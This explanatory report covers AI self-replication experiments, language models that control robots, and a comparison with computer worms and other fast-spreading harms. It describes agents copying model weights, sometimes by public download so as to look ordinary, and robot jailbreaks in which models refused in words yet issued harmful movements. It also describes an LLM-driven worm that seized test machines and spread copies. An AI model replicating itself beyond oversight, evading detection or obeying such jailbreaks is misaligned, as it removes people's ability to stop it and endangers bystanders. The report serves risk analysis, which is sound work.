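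O'Reilly also objects that sending a 100 GB replica across a company's network for every new machine would be hard to miss. This is convincing for an office network, but less so for the places where a large model could run, because people who operate AI servers routinely move files of that size. The agents also didn't always send the weights from one machine to the next. In some runs, they worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. Such a download would look like ordinary use.

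The value of m is even more uncertain. Every prompt in the experiments named the machine to attack. An agent on the internet would have to find machines that it could reach and break into, and that had the right chips. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, and the smaller Qwen models each needed a single high-end chip with 80 GB of memory. Few servers exposed to the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding them is probably the main bottleneck. If only one vulnerable server in 1,000 were suitable, a copy with a 33% success rate would have to search more than 3,000 vulnerable servers to replace itself more than once.

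An agent with money could avoid this search by renting machines. Renting the chip for one of the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,000 copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The copies would have to earn or steal that much, and the agent would need to get past the identity checks that every model in RepliBench failed. The rental companies could also shut the copies down as soon as they noticed them.

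### Copies on household devices

A model that could run on ordinary devices would have far more potential targets. Anthropic reported experiments on this possibility on 12 October 2026. It chose devices such as television boxes and smart ovens because their security is usually poor, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Its researchers tested whether an agent could find other devices, set itself up on them and continue from there. They did not test whether it could break into the devices because, they said, earlier work had already shown that small models could do so.

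According to the Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* ("Anthropic warns") (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the process on all eight test devices in four of five runs. But GLM-5.2 is too large to run on a cheap device. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. One with 9 billion parameters installed a working language model on eight of nine kinds of device but couldn't finish the sequence.

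Anthropic estimates that a model small enough for these devices could replicate on its own by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. This estimate is extrapolated from simplified tests that left out the break-in, which real devices would require. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the researchers are less certain about what form replication might take. They say it could be a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices or a powerful hacking model that quickly breaks into data centres.

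Television boxes are plentiful but have very little computing power. Anthropic's researchers got 15 of them to run one fairly large model together, though slowly. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices built with conventional malware, infected around two million machines, and Anthropic puts the combined computing power of a network that size at about 40 specialised AI chips. If those chips were H100s, they could run roughly 400 copies of the human-level system that Karnofsky imagined, ignoring any losses from spreading the work over so many slow connections. The network would be very hard to switch off, but it would fall far short of a country of geniuses. The hijacked devices could also do harm in ways that take little intelligence, such as flooding websites with traffic.

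### Exact copies don't evolve

Biological replicators are hard to control partly because they evolve. Bacteria become resistant to a drug when the few that happen to survive it leave offspring that also survive. Hintze argues that a language model that copies its weight file can't evolve this way, because exact copies have no differences for selection to act on. Any weakness defenders found in one replica's weights would also be in every other replica's.

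Hintze tested whether models could reproduce with errors that their offspring inherit. An AI model wrote a 1,791-byte program, and a tiny language model memorised it. When Hintze's software prompts the tiny model, it recites the program. The software then runs the recited text, which trains a new tiny model to recite the same text. Like the description in von Neumann's self-replicating machine, the text is both followed as instructions and copied to the offspring. Mistakes in the recitation act as mutations.

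At first, almost every mistake broke the program. Hintze then gave a deliberately poor replicator some settings that could change without breaking it, and let 100 of these replicators compete for a fixed amount of computing. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. In another experiment, the text also carried a set of rules for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The rules worked perfectly after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip.

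These models have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and they can do almost nothing except reproduce. But Hintze thinks someone could already breed one to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks, which would make it more like an evolving computer virus than a chatbot.

Large models are much harder to breed. Randomly changing the weights mostly breaks the ability to copy, and many of Hintze's populations died out as a result. Twelve others survived by disabling the line of code that caused the mutations, after which they copied themselves exactly and stopped evolving. A parent can instead teach a new model by generating text for it to learn from. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained models available. After about two days on a powerful chip, the child could recite the replication program, but on standard tests it had recovered only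 about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. He estimates that producing 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. The smallest model that wrote a working replication program was 45 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B.

Replicas with identical weights can still start to behave differently, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the text it receives. In Anthropic's experiments, each copy of a small Qwen model passed notes to the next about what had worked and what had failed. The share of successful attempts rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. The notes change as they are passed on, and copying a text file takes almost no computation. This weakens the reassurance in Hintze's argument, since a population of exact copies could still learn to get past a defence. The notes can stop a model from repeating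 mistakes, though they can't give it abilities that its weights lack.

### Replication in developers' safety rules

Developers used to treat replication as one of the main warning signs of a dangerous model. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, counted self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued that a misbehaving AI agent can do only limited damage while people can easily catch it and shut it down, and that replication could remove that limit.

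Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened their rules on self-replication, as Air and colleagues describe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model capable of autonomous replication. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made this ability a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the list of abilities that trigger ASL-3. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication from its tracked risks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

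There is a reasonable case for both companies' decision to relax their rules, although the timing looks bad because the measured ability was rising quickly. Copying files and starting a server are ordinary skills, and Pan and colleagues found them in models that nobody considers dangerous. A rule that stopped every model with those skills would stop most useful agents. The skills that would let replicas spread, such as breaking into well-defended machines or earning money under a false identity, are rarer, and developers can test for them separately. This approach works only if developers run those tests and somebody also checks what happens when one agent has all of these skills together, as Palisade did.

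Even strict rules at Anthropic and OpenAI would not prevent every case of self-replication, because the models that copied their own weights in these experiments were open-weight models from other developers. No company can withdraw those models. An agent built on a closed model can also install an open-weight model on another machine while its own weights stay on the developer's servers, as Claude did in Palisade's tests.

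## Experiments on language models that control robots

An AI model can't push, cut or carry anything until it controls a machine that can, whether it is a replica or an instance started by a company. Researchers have connected language models to robot arms and to small wheeled or four-legged robots to test whether the models will agree to harmful physical tasks and whether they can do physical tasks. Models have agreed to harmful tasks far too often, but they are still much worse at moving things than at writing programs.

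### From an instruction to a movement

In one common design, the language model only plans, and other software makes the robot move. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) calls the planner the orchestrator and the other software the executor. The harness works as it does for any AI agent, except that the commands are ready-made movements such as "go to" or "pick up". The model looks at the latest camera images and picks a movement, along with any necessary details, such as which object to pick up. The executor turns this choice into motor commands, then the model gets new images and chooses again.

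The other design uses a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs the movements itself. Engineers train it on recordings of robots at work. RT-2, an early VLA from Google, predicts a short string of numbers much as a chatbot predicts words. The numbers specify how far the robot should move and turn its hand and how far it should open its gripper. The robot then takes another picture, and the VLA predicts the next string. Some companies combine the designs by having a VLA carry out the planner's instructions.

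A large planner can take several seconds to reply. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 1.5 metres in three seconds, so the reply is based on images that are out of date. Faster models reduce this problem. Helix, a system from the robot maker Figure, joins a slow model that interprets the scene to a fast one that controls the robot. The fast model issues 200 commands a second, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 millimetres between commands.

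The two designs make different kinds of errors. A planner may misread an image, send the robot to the wrong place, or treat a failed movement as successful. A VLA makes many small errors, and each one changes what the camera sees next, which can take the robot further from the situations in its training recordings. Even with a 98% success rate per movement, a robot has only a 67% chance of completing a 20-movement task unless it detects and corrects its mistakes.

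### Whether models agree to harmful tasks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training still works when a model controls a robot arm. Their system had the model produce a spoken answer and a list of movements at the same time. They wrote 277 requests for harmful acts, including physical attacks, sabotage and invasions of privacy.

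GPT-4 Turbo produced the harmful movements 25% of the time when asked directly. Existing jailbreaks for chatbots lowered the rate to between 1% and 14%, because they caused the model to stop responding as the controller of a robot. Three kinds of attack designed for robots raised the rate to between 65% and 83%.

In some cases the model refused a request in its spoken answer but still included the harmful act in its list of movements. The robot carries out the list, so the refusal did not prevent the act. *BadRobot* suggests that safety training covers ordinary language better than lists of commands, which look more like computer code. Models also complied with some harmful requests that described the movements without naming the harm.

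On two real robot arms, the attacks worked in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for direct requests. A trial counted as a success if the arm made the requested movement, so the results don't measure how badly it could have hurt someone. One defence was a program that checked whether the model's words and movements agreed. In tests on a small open-weight model, it cut the success rate from 36% to 21% for attacks that exploit a mismatch between the two, but only from 60% to 58% for attacks that reworded the request, presumably because the model then complied in both words and movements.

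*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness without using a robot. The researchers told four chatbots from December 2023 that they were controlling a robot, then asked them to rate tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted a request to move people's mobility aids out of their reach, with no mention of permission. All four rejected a task explicitly described as "sexual predation", but two accepted a request to photograph a shower room at regular intervals.

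Azeem and colleagues consider a model unsafe for general use in robots if it fails even once, much as engineers ground an aircraft when a critical part fails its first tests. This is a sensible standard for approving a product, but failing it is weak evidence of how often a robot would do harm, especially since they gave each chatbot each task only once under each set of instructions. In a summary for Carnegie Mellon University, Lindahl (2025) wrote that robots had failed the tests, but only chatbots were tested.

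The largest of these studies is Nakao and Takemoto's *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions each in a simulated hospital room. The models could choose from 11 robot skills, and the software treated every command as successful. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked the responses against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. It found violations in 54.4% of responses on average, ranging from 6.3% for the safest model to 98.1% for the least safe.

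The models accepted instructions to ignore an emergency or change the settings of a medical device more often than instructions to steal supplies or wreck equipment. Some of the device instructions are ambiguous. For example, one is to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine immediately. A doctor could legitimately give that order, and a robot that refused it might also harm the patient. The average therefore probably overstates how often models would help with obvious abuse. But a hospital robot would face the same ambiguity and would have to work out who was giving the order.

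Newer models did better, so the results from 2023 and 2024 are likely to overstate the risk from today's leading models. The median violation rate was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. This gap matters because anyone can put an open-weight model in a robot, and old versions stay available after safer ones come out. Reminding the 17 worst models to behave responsibly lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made one of them refuse 96% of harmless requests, up from 7%.

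### How well models control robots

Sharrock and colleagues tested planning on a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, which was so simple that it hardly needed an executor. The models could make it drive, turn, take photographs and send messages, and had to use it to deliver butter to someone in an office. Each model made 30 attempts at all or part of the job. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 (40%), one more than Claude Opus 4.1. Three people who steered the same robot through a web page averaged 95%. One model drove off the edge of some stairs after approaching them to take a photograph as a warning. No model succeeded when the person it was looking for had moved.

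Models are much better at programming a robot than at steering it. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers with no expertise in robotics tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't. In *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. The model finished four tasks in under 10 minutes. The same four tasks had taken the earlier team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes.

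The four tasks mostly involved software work, such as connecting to the robot's sensors. Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the robot to push the ball back to the start, although people had done it with a hand controller. A finished program can react quickly without waiting for the model, but Opus 4.7's program didn't correct the robot's movements well enough when the ball rolled off course.

Researchers have also tested general-purpose models without a VLA or ready-made movements. The model chooses where each hand should go next, and ordinary software works out the joint angles. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* cites an early example from 2024, in which GPT-4 planned the path of a robot's hand but needed separate programs to find the objects. Several more tests followed in 2026. *JustRUA* (2026) notes that the standard harness for one such test keeps images from only the last two observations, so the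 model needs written notes to remember anything it saw earlier.

Language models often perform badly when they control robots directly. In a 2026 Anthropic study by Berman and colleagues, models completed between 0% and 5.5% of simulated tasks with a robot arm. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 2,100 attempts at 42 simulated tasks, it averaged a 22.5% success rate, higher than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same software. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the specialised models.

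| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31% | 2% |
| Coping with unfamiliar variations | 31% | 11% |
| Relying on memory | 39% | 47% |
| Many steps in a row | 8% | 20% |
| Precise movement | 4% | 17% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra also received written advice about each task, which the specialised models did not, so its narrow overall lead is not very meaningful. Its uneven results are more informative. It could arrange numbered objects to make the largest number, which takes understanding, but it repeatedly failed to build a tower, in one case because it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

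Controlling real robots is harder still. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* that the real-arm tests for *An Unexpected Robot Policy* were stopped after 33 recorded trials because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged the equipment. Leet and colleagues tested nine models on a real two-armed robot, with software that limited how far an arm could move at once. The models had 40 actions to complete jobs such as stacking bowls or putting objects in a safe. The best scored between 45% and 48%, mostly by completing parts of each job.

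The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. This trend can't continue for long, because the best score, 48%, can double only once before reaching the maximum. Another weakness is that Leet and colleagues had Astra grade the videos, including those of its own trials. Still, the improvement is hard to dismiss, since all five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, while none of the four weaker ones did so in more than 25%.

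More time also helps. Leet and colleagues describe another study, by Jia and colleagues, in which Astra could write programs as well as choose movements. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of tasks such as folding towels and assembling parts. But each attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars, so Astra is not yet practical for factory work. Someone who wanted to do harm might accept the expense and delay if the victim could not leave in the meantime.

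### The missing sense of touch

In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks criticised companies that expect humanoid robots to learn to use their hands from videos of people at work. He thinks more videos won't be enough, because they don't record what the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand sense. He described an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to light a match after her fingertips were numbed. He argued that AI learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers had found good ways to record sound and pictures, and that they have no comparable way to record touch.

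The 2026 results partly support him. Astra did worst at precise movement, and in one of Leet and colleagues' trials Claude Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen lid so clumsily that it shot out of reach. In the bowl-stacking task, the walls of the bowls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught one or closed on nothing, a difference a person would have felt. The stronger models worked around this by lifting the gripper and looking to see whether the bowl came with it, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding.

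So vision can replace touch in some tasks, if the robot has time to check. Brooks's argument still looks strong for quick or delicate work, such as repairing a power station or assembling another robot. Clumsy hands would therefore delay an AI system that needed to keep itself running without people. They offer less protection against harms that require no dexterity, such as blocking a fire exit or driving a heavy machine into someone.

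### How much harm one robot can do

The harm a robot can do directly depends on its force, speed, energy and reach. Standards for robots that work beside people set limits on these. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, describe a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. For a moving machine of mass m and speed v, the energy is

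E = ½mv²

so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A robot arm with 5 kg of moving parts has 10 joules at two metres per second. A 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules, more than 14,000 times as much. An AI system that wanted to injure people would do far better with a car than with most robots now in laboratories.

Engineers can enforce such limits with hardware or simple software that the model can't change, and these work even if someone has jailbroken the model. But they don't cover every hazard. A force that is harmless when spread over ten square centimetres of an open palm produces 1,000 times the pressure at a knife point of one square millimetre. A humanoid also can't always stop safely, because cutting its power may make it fall over. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from full-size walking robots.

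A robot can also do serious harm with very little force if people rely on it. The hospital robot in Nakao and Takemoto's test could let a patient die by ignoring an alarm, and no limit on speed or force would prevent that. Feng and colleagues want robots to check whether each planned action is safe in its surroundings, as well as whether the instruction's wording is acceptable. This would catch more dangerous actions, but it would require much of the understanding that the models lack.

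### When every robot has the same flaw

One robot can hurt only the people near it, but a fleet can hurt people in many places at once if its robots fail together. Suppose there are 10,000 robots, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day. If the failures are independent, there is about one a day, and the chance of more than ten on the same day is roughly one in 100 million. Now suppose instead that the robots share a flaw that has a one in 10,000 chance of taking effect on any given day, making them all fail at once. This would happen about once every 27 years on average. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, but the first mass failure could overwhelm the emergency services, and there would have been no earlier accidents to learn from.

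Robots that run the same model share its weaknesses. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could arrange a scene or write an instruction that leads a VLA to do something dangerous. If a misleading sign works on one robot, it may well work on every other robot with the same weights. Feng and colleagues point out that whole fleets also receive shared models and updates over the internet, so one bad update could reach every robot within hours. The company could send a repair over the same connection, unless an attacker had taken control of it.

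An attack could also spread from robot to robot. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including its Go2 robot dog and G1 humanoid. An attacker within range could take full control of a robot, which could then do the same to other vulnerable Unitree robots nearby without anyone's help. The researchers warned that this could happen but didn't report an outbreak.

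Such a worm would keep spreading only if each hijacked robot, on average, came within Bluetooth range of more than one other vulnerable robot before someone repaired it. That could easily happen in a warehouse or a robotics laboratory, but a robot dog alone in a house would infect nothing. If attackers could exploit a flaw over the internet, the robots would not need to be near each other.

The worm would also be an ordinary program without a language model. Few robots carry a computer that could run a large model, so an AI agent would probably not copy itself into them. It wouldn't need to, because one agent on a server could send orders to every hijacked robot with an internet connection. The number of vulnerable robots and the agent's ability to steer them would limit the harm, and today's models steer robots badly.

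### Rules for embodied AI

Most safety rules for robots assume that a machine does a known job in a known place. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues compared the rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain. They concluded that rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars don't cover highly autonomous machines that keep learning after they are sold. It also isn't always clear who must pay when such a machine injures someone. They recommended compulsory testing and certification, clearer liability, and industry standards to use until laws cover these machines. Azeem and Hundt's team also wants independent certification, and Azeem told Lindahl that the standard should be at least as high as for a new medical device or drug.

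By late 2026 the EU had passed rules that partly address this. Its new Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-related software from tampering, and requires outside assessment of some machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning. But the regulation doesn't apply until January 2027, and Perlo and colleagues had already complained that it overlaps confusingly with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

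A robot's certificate also means little once an update has replaced its model. In the experiments, Astra and GPT-5.5 used the same software to control the same simulated robot, and one succeeded about 25 times as often as the other. Regulators could require a new test after each major update and make companies send updates to a few hundred robots before the rest. Companies would also need a way to stop their robots that doesn't depend on the updated software.

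## How fast earlier technologies spread harm

Ordinary computer worms have already spread much faster than any AI model has copied itself. In the fastest worm outbreak measured, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm's code was 376 bytes long. Worms are the closest precedent for self-copying AI because both would use the same machines and connections. But worms have done little physical harm, so this section also covers bombs, epidemics and cars.

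### Worms from 1988 to 2003

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released the first worm to spread widely on the internet. It kept reinstalling itself on the same machines until they became too slow to use. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and circulated fixes within days. *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a 2001 discussion among network operators on NANOG, repeats an estimate that the Morris worm infected 10% of the computers then on the internet, or about 6,000 machines. That estimate was a rough guess, and nobody measured the doubling time.

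Measurements were much better by July 2001, when a worm called Code Red attacked computers running Microsoft's web server software. Researchers could monitor large blocks of unused internet addresses, where almost all traffic came from programs searching at random. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours and put the cost, including later strains, at over $2.6 billion. The worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute at its peak, according to the research group CAIDA.

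Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

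A simple formula accounts for most of the difference. Both worms tried internet addresses at random, and there were 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses. If V machines are vulnerable and each infected machine tries s addresses a second, then early in the outbreak each infected machine finds

g = sV/2³²

new victims a second, and the doubling time is ln 2/g. Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second from each machine. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, g is 0.07 and the doubling time is about 10 seconds, close to what the researchers measured. Working backwards from Code Red's 37 minutes gives only about four addresses a second. Slammer had roughly a fifth as many victims to find, but it searched about a thousand times faster.

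The Slammer worm could spread quickly because it was small. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, explain that the earlier worm Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, which usually never came. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message that it could send without waiting for a reply, so only the speed of the internet connection limited it. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had warned months before Slammer appeared that attackers could rapidly take over vast numbers of machines.

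Slammer soon slowed its own spread by congesting the internet. After about three minutes, its copies were sending more than 55 million messages a second, and parts of the internet could carry no more. The worm then ran out of vulnerable machines. Many network operators blocked its messages within an hour, which relieved the congestion but saved almost no computers, because Slammer had already reached nearly all the vulnerable ones. The operators were lucky that hardly anything important used the same channel. If Slammer had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic might have done more damage than the worm.

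Code Red also began to run short of new machines to infect, but its author had set it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month. It started again on 1 August and found many machines that still had the flaw.

The Slammer worm contained no instructions to damage anything, but the congestion it caused disabled part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the terminals that emergency call handlers used in Bellevue, Washington. It also led airlines to cancel flights. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited six months earlier.

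### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, one of the two best-known worms of 2017, encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. It struck on Friday 12 May and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch by registering a previously unregistered web address. The worm tried to contact this address before locking a machine, and stopped if it got an answer.

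By then WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's hospitals and ambulances. It had locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 had mostly shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some staff went back to pen and paper. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was more than 19,000.

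The NHS's technology agency had sent out critical alerts about the patch in March and April. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. Most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so their owners had only needed to install the patch.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used patient records to compare infected hospitals with the rest. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients in the week of the attack and lost £5.9 million worth of activity. The government's estimate, which covered more of the NHS, was about £19 million in lost output and £73 million to recover data and restore systems.

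Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but their margin of error was about 0.1 deaths per hospital trust per day, so they could have missed roughly 20 extra deaths across 34 trusts in a week. They also didn't count patients who died on the wards or after a delayed cancer appointment. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a later study of English hospitals, found that those affected by WannaCry scored worse on a mortality index for 2017. This is weak evidence that the worm killed people, since one bad week can't account for much of a year's deaths and hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems. But it is a reason not to treat the first study as proof that nobody died.

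NotPetya, which scrambled files beyond recovery, followed on 27 June 2017. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack, which was aimed at Ukraine. The attackers hid NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian tax software. Once inside a company's network, it spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and by using passwords it collected, so a single unpatched computer could expose patched ones.

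NotPetya's victims included the shipping company Maersk, and ships and lorries queued at terminals that could no longer process containers. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts NotPetya's total cost at over $10 billion. Much of the loss fell on firms that the worm never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that losses among the victims' customers amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold, and that customers with few other suppliers lost most.

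NotPetya had no kill switch, but it slowed because it searched mainly inside the networks it had entered and because companies unplugged their network cables. Slammer spread much faster, but restarting a computer removed it because it never saved itself to disk. The damage therefore depended on what the worm did to each machine and how badly people needed that machine, and had little to do with doubling time.

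### Bombs, epidemics and cars

A nuclear weapon cannot copy itself, which was the basis of Joy's contrast between bombs and replicators. It releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and no computer worm has killed people on that scale. But the United States needed about three years and well over 100,000 workers to build the first bombs. Production then sped up, and the American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, doubling about every 20 months. Even with a superpower's funding, that was slower than the yearly doubling in the robot models.

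Once someone has launched a nuclear missile, people can do almost nothing to limit the harm, so the useful controls all come before launch. Governments guard uranium and plutonium, watch one another's factories and threaten to retaliate. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because of these controls and perhaps partly because of luck.

Epidemics grow much more slowly than worms but do far more harm to people. In many countries, COVID-19 cases doubled roughly every three days in March 2020. If its reproduction number is R in a population with no immunity, an epidemic starts to shrink once the immune share of the population exceeds

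1 − 1/R

which is two-thirds when R is 3. People can make it shrink sooner by staying at home. Restrictions turned the first wave around within weeks in many places, and vaccines arrived about a year after scientists identified the virus.

The same formula shows why partial protection did so little against Slammer. At its starting speed, with unlimited targets, one infected machine would have infected about 290 others in the hour before many operators responded. To keep that number below one, owners would have had to patch about 99.7% of the machines in advance. Patching half would have halved the number of victims, but infections would still have doubled every 17 seconds.

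Cars spread only as fast as factories could build them and people bought them. The number of registered vehicles in the United States rose from about 470,000 in 1910 to 9.2 million in 1920, doubling about every 2.3 years. Road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or very roughly one for every thousand vehicles. Over a few decades, that is far more deaths than nuclear weapons have caused. But most fatal crashes kill only one or two people, so governments and manufacturers could learn from early accidents before there were many more cars. Seat belts, better roads and drink-driving laws helped cut American deaths per mile driven by about 95% over the century since the early 1920s.

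Industrial machines also mostly injure one worker at a time. The exceptions are installations that hold large amounts of dangerous material. In 1984, a gas leak from a single pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, most of them within days. An AI agent that could operate existing equipment could do more harm with a plant like that than with a thousand ordinary machines.

The last row of the table uses Palisade's chain of copies across four rented machines. The 54 minutes comes from one successful chain in a laboratory test, so it isn't a measured doubling time.

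| Technology | Doubling or build time | Ceiling | Physical harm per unit | What stopped or limited it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Not measured | Perhaps 10% of the internet's computers | None known | Fixes and cleaning by administrators | Days |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | Over 359,000 computers infected | None known | Fewer new targets, then its own timer | Under 14 hours |
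| Slammer | 8.5 seconds at first | At least 75,000 computers infected | Indirect, through lost services | Clogged networks, then a lack of targets | About 10 minutes |
| WannaCry | Not measured | Over 200,000 computers affected | Indirect, through delayed treatment | A kill switch | Less than a day |
| NotPetya | Not measured | Computers on the networks it entered | Indirect, through halted ports and factories | A lack of targets, and disconnection | Hours to stop; weeks or more to repair |
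| Nuclear weapon | About 3 years for the first; 20 months to double the US stockpile in the 1950s | Special materials and state budgets | Up to 140,000 deaths from one bomb | Deterrence, treaties and control of materials; nothing once it explodes | Decades |
| Epidemic (COVID-19) | About 3 days early on | People without immunity | Death in around 1% of infections or fewer before vaccines | Changed behaviour, then immunity | Weeks for the first wave; a year for vaccines |
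| Cars | 2.3 years in the US, 1910–20 | Buyers, roads and fuel | Very roughly one death a year per 1,000 vehicles | Safer cars, roads and laws, which reduced the harm | Decades |
| Self-copying model (**laboratory figure**) | About 54 minutes per link | Vulnerable machines with suitable chips | None shown | The researchers ended the experiment | 2 hours 41 minutes |

### Why a model spreads more slowly than a worm

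A model's weights are far larger than a worm. The largest set that Air and colleagues had agents copy was about 119 GB, nearly 300 million times the size of Slammer's message. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, Slammer's message takes about 30 millionths of a second to send, and the weights take more than two and a half hours. The weights would still take 95 seconds over a connection 100 times faster, long enough for the number of machines infected with Slammer to double 11 times.

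The model in the four-machine chain was smaller, and sending the file was only part of its work, so faster connections would speed up self-copying only to a point.

Even so, 54 minutes isn't far from the 37-minute doubling time of Code Red, which infected over 359,000 machines in less than a day. If every copy could repeat the laboratory result each time, a population of models would grow at a comparable speed.

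But Code Red had far more targets than a large AI model would, because it could infect almost any server running the faulty software. Since 2013, scanning programs have been able to check all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses for a particular service in under an hour, but a scan rarely reveals whether a server has the chips a large model needs.

An AI system could avoid the search for chips by writing and releasing a small conventional worm instead of copying itself. The worm would contain no AI, so it could run on ordinary computers and spread as fast as the flaw it exploited allowed. Switching off the model would not stop it. This is a faster way to do harm than sending weights around the world, and it needs only one instance of a model that is good enough at finding flaws and writing code. Limits on what models will help with and faster installation of patches could prevent it.

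### A worm that adapts

WannaCry was helpless against a computer with the right patch. A worm driven by a language model could look for another weakness instead.

Guan and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single high-end chip, for its reasoning. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on a sealed test network of 33 virtual machines with various planted weaknesses. The machines included Windows and Linux servers and simulated household devices. On average, the worm took full control of 23 machines and started functioning copies of itself on 20. In some runs, the copies reached a seventh generation.

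A machine without a suitable chip ran only the harness and sent its requests to a model on another machine. This avoids much of the difficulty with large weights, because the worm has to install the model only on the few machines that can run it. It also makes cheap devices useful targets. But these devices still depend on chips elsewhere, so a worm with a million devices and ten chips would spend most of its time waiting for the model's output.

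The worm identified the planted weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, usually because it made mistakes in the attack code. It made up for this by trying again. If one copy failed against a machine, another could try later with a different approach. The copies also shared any passwords they found.

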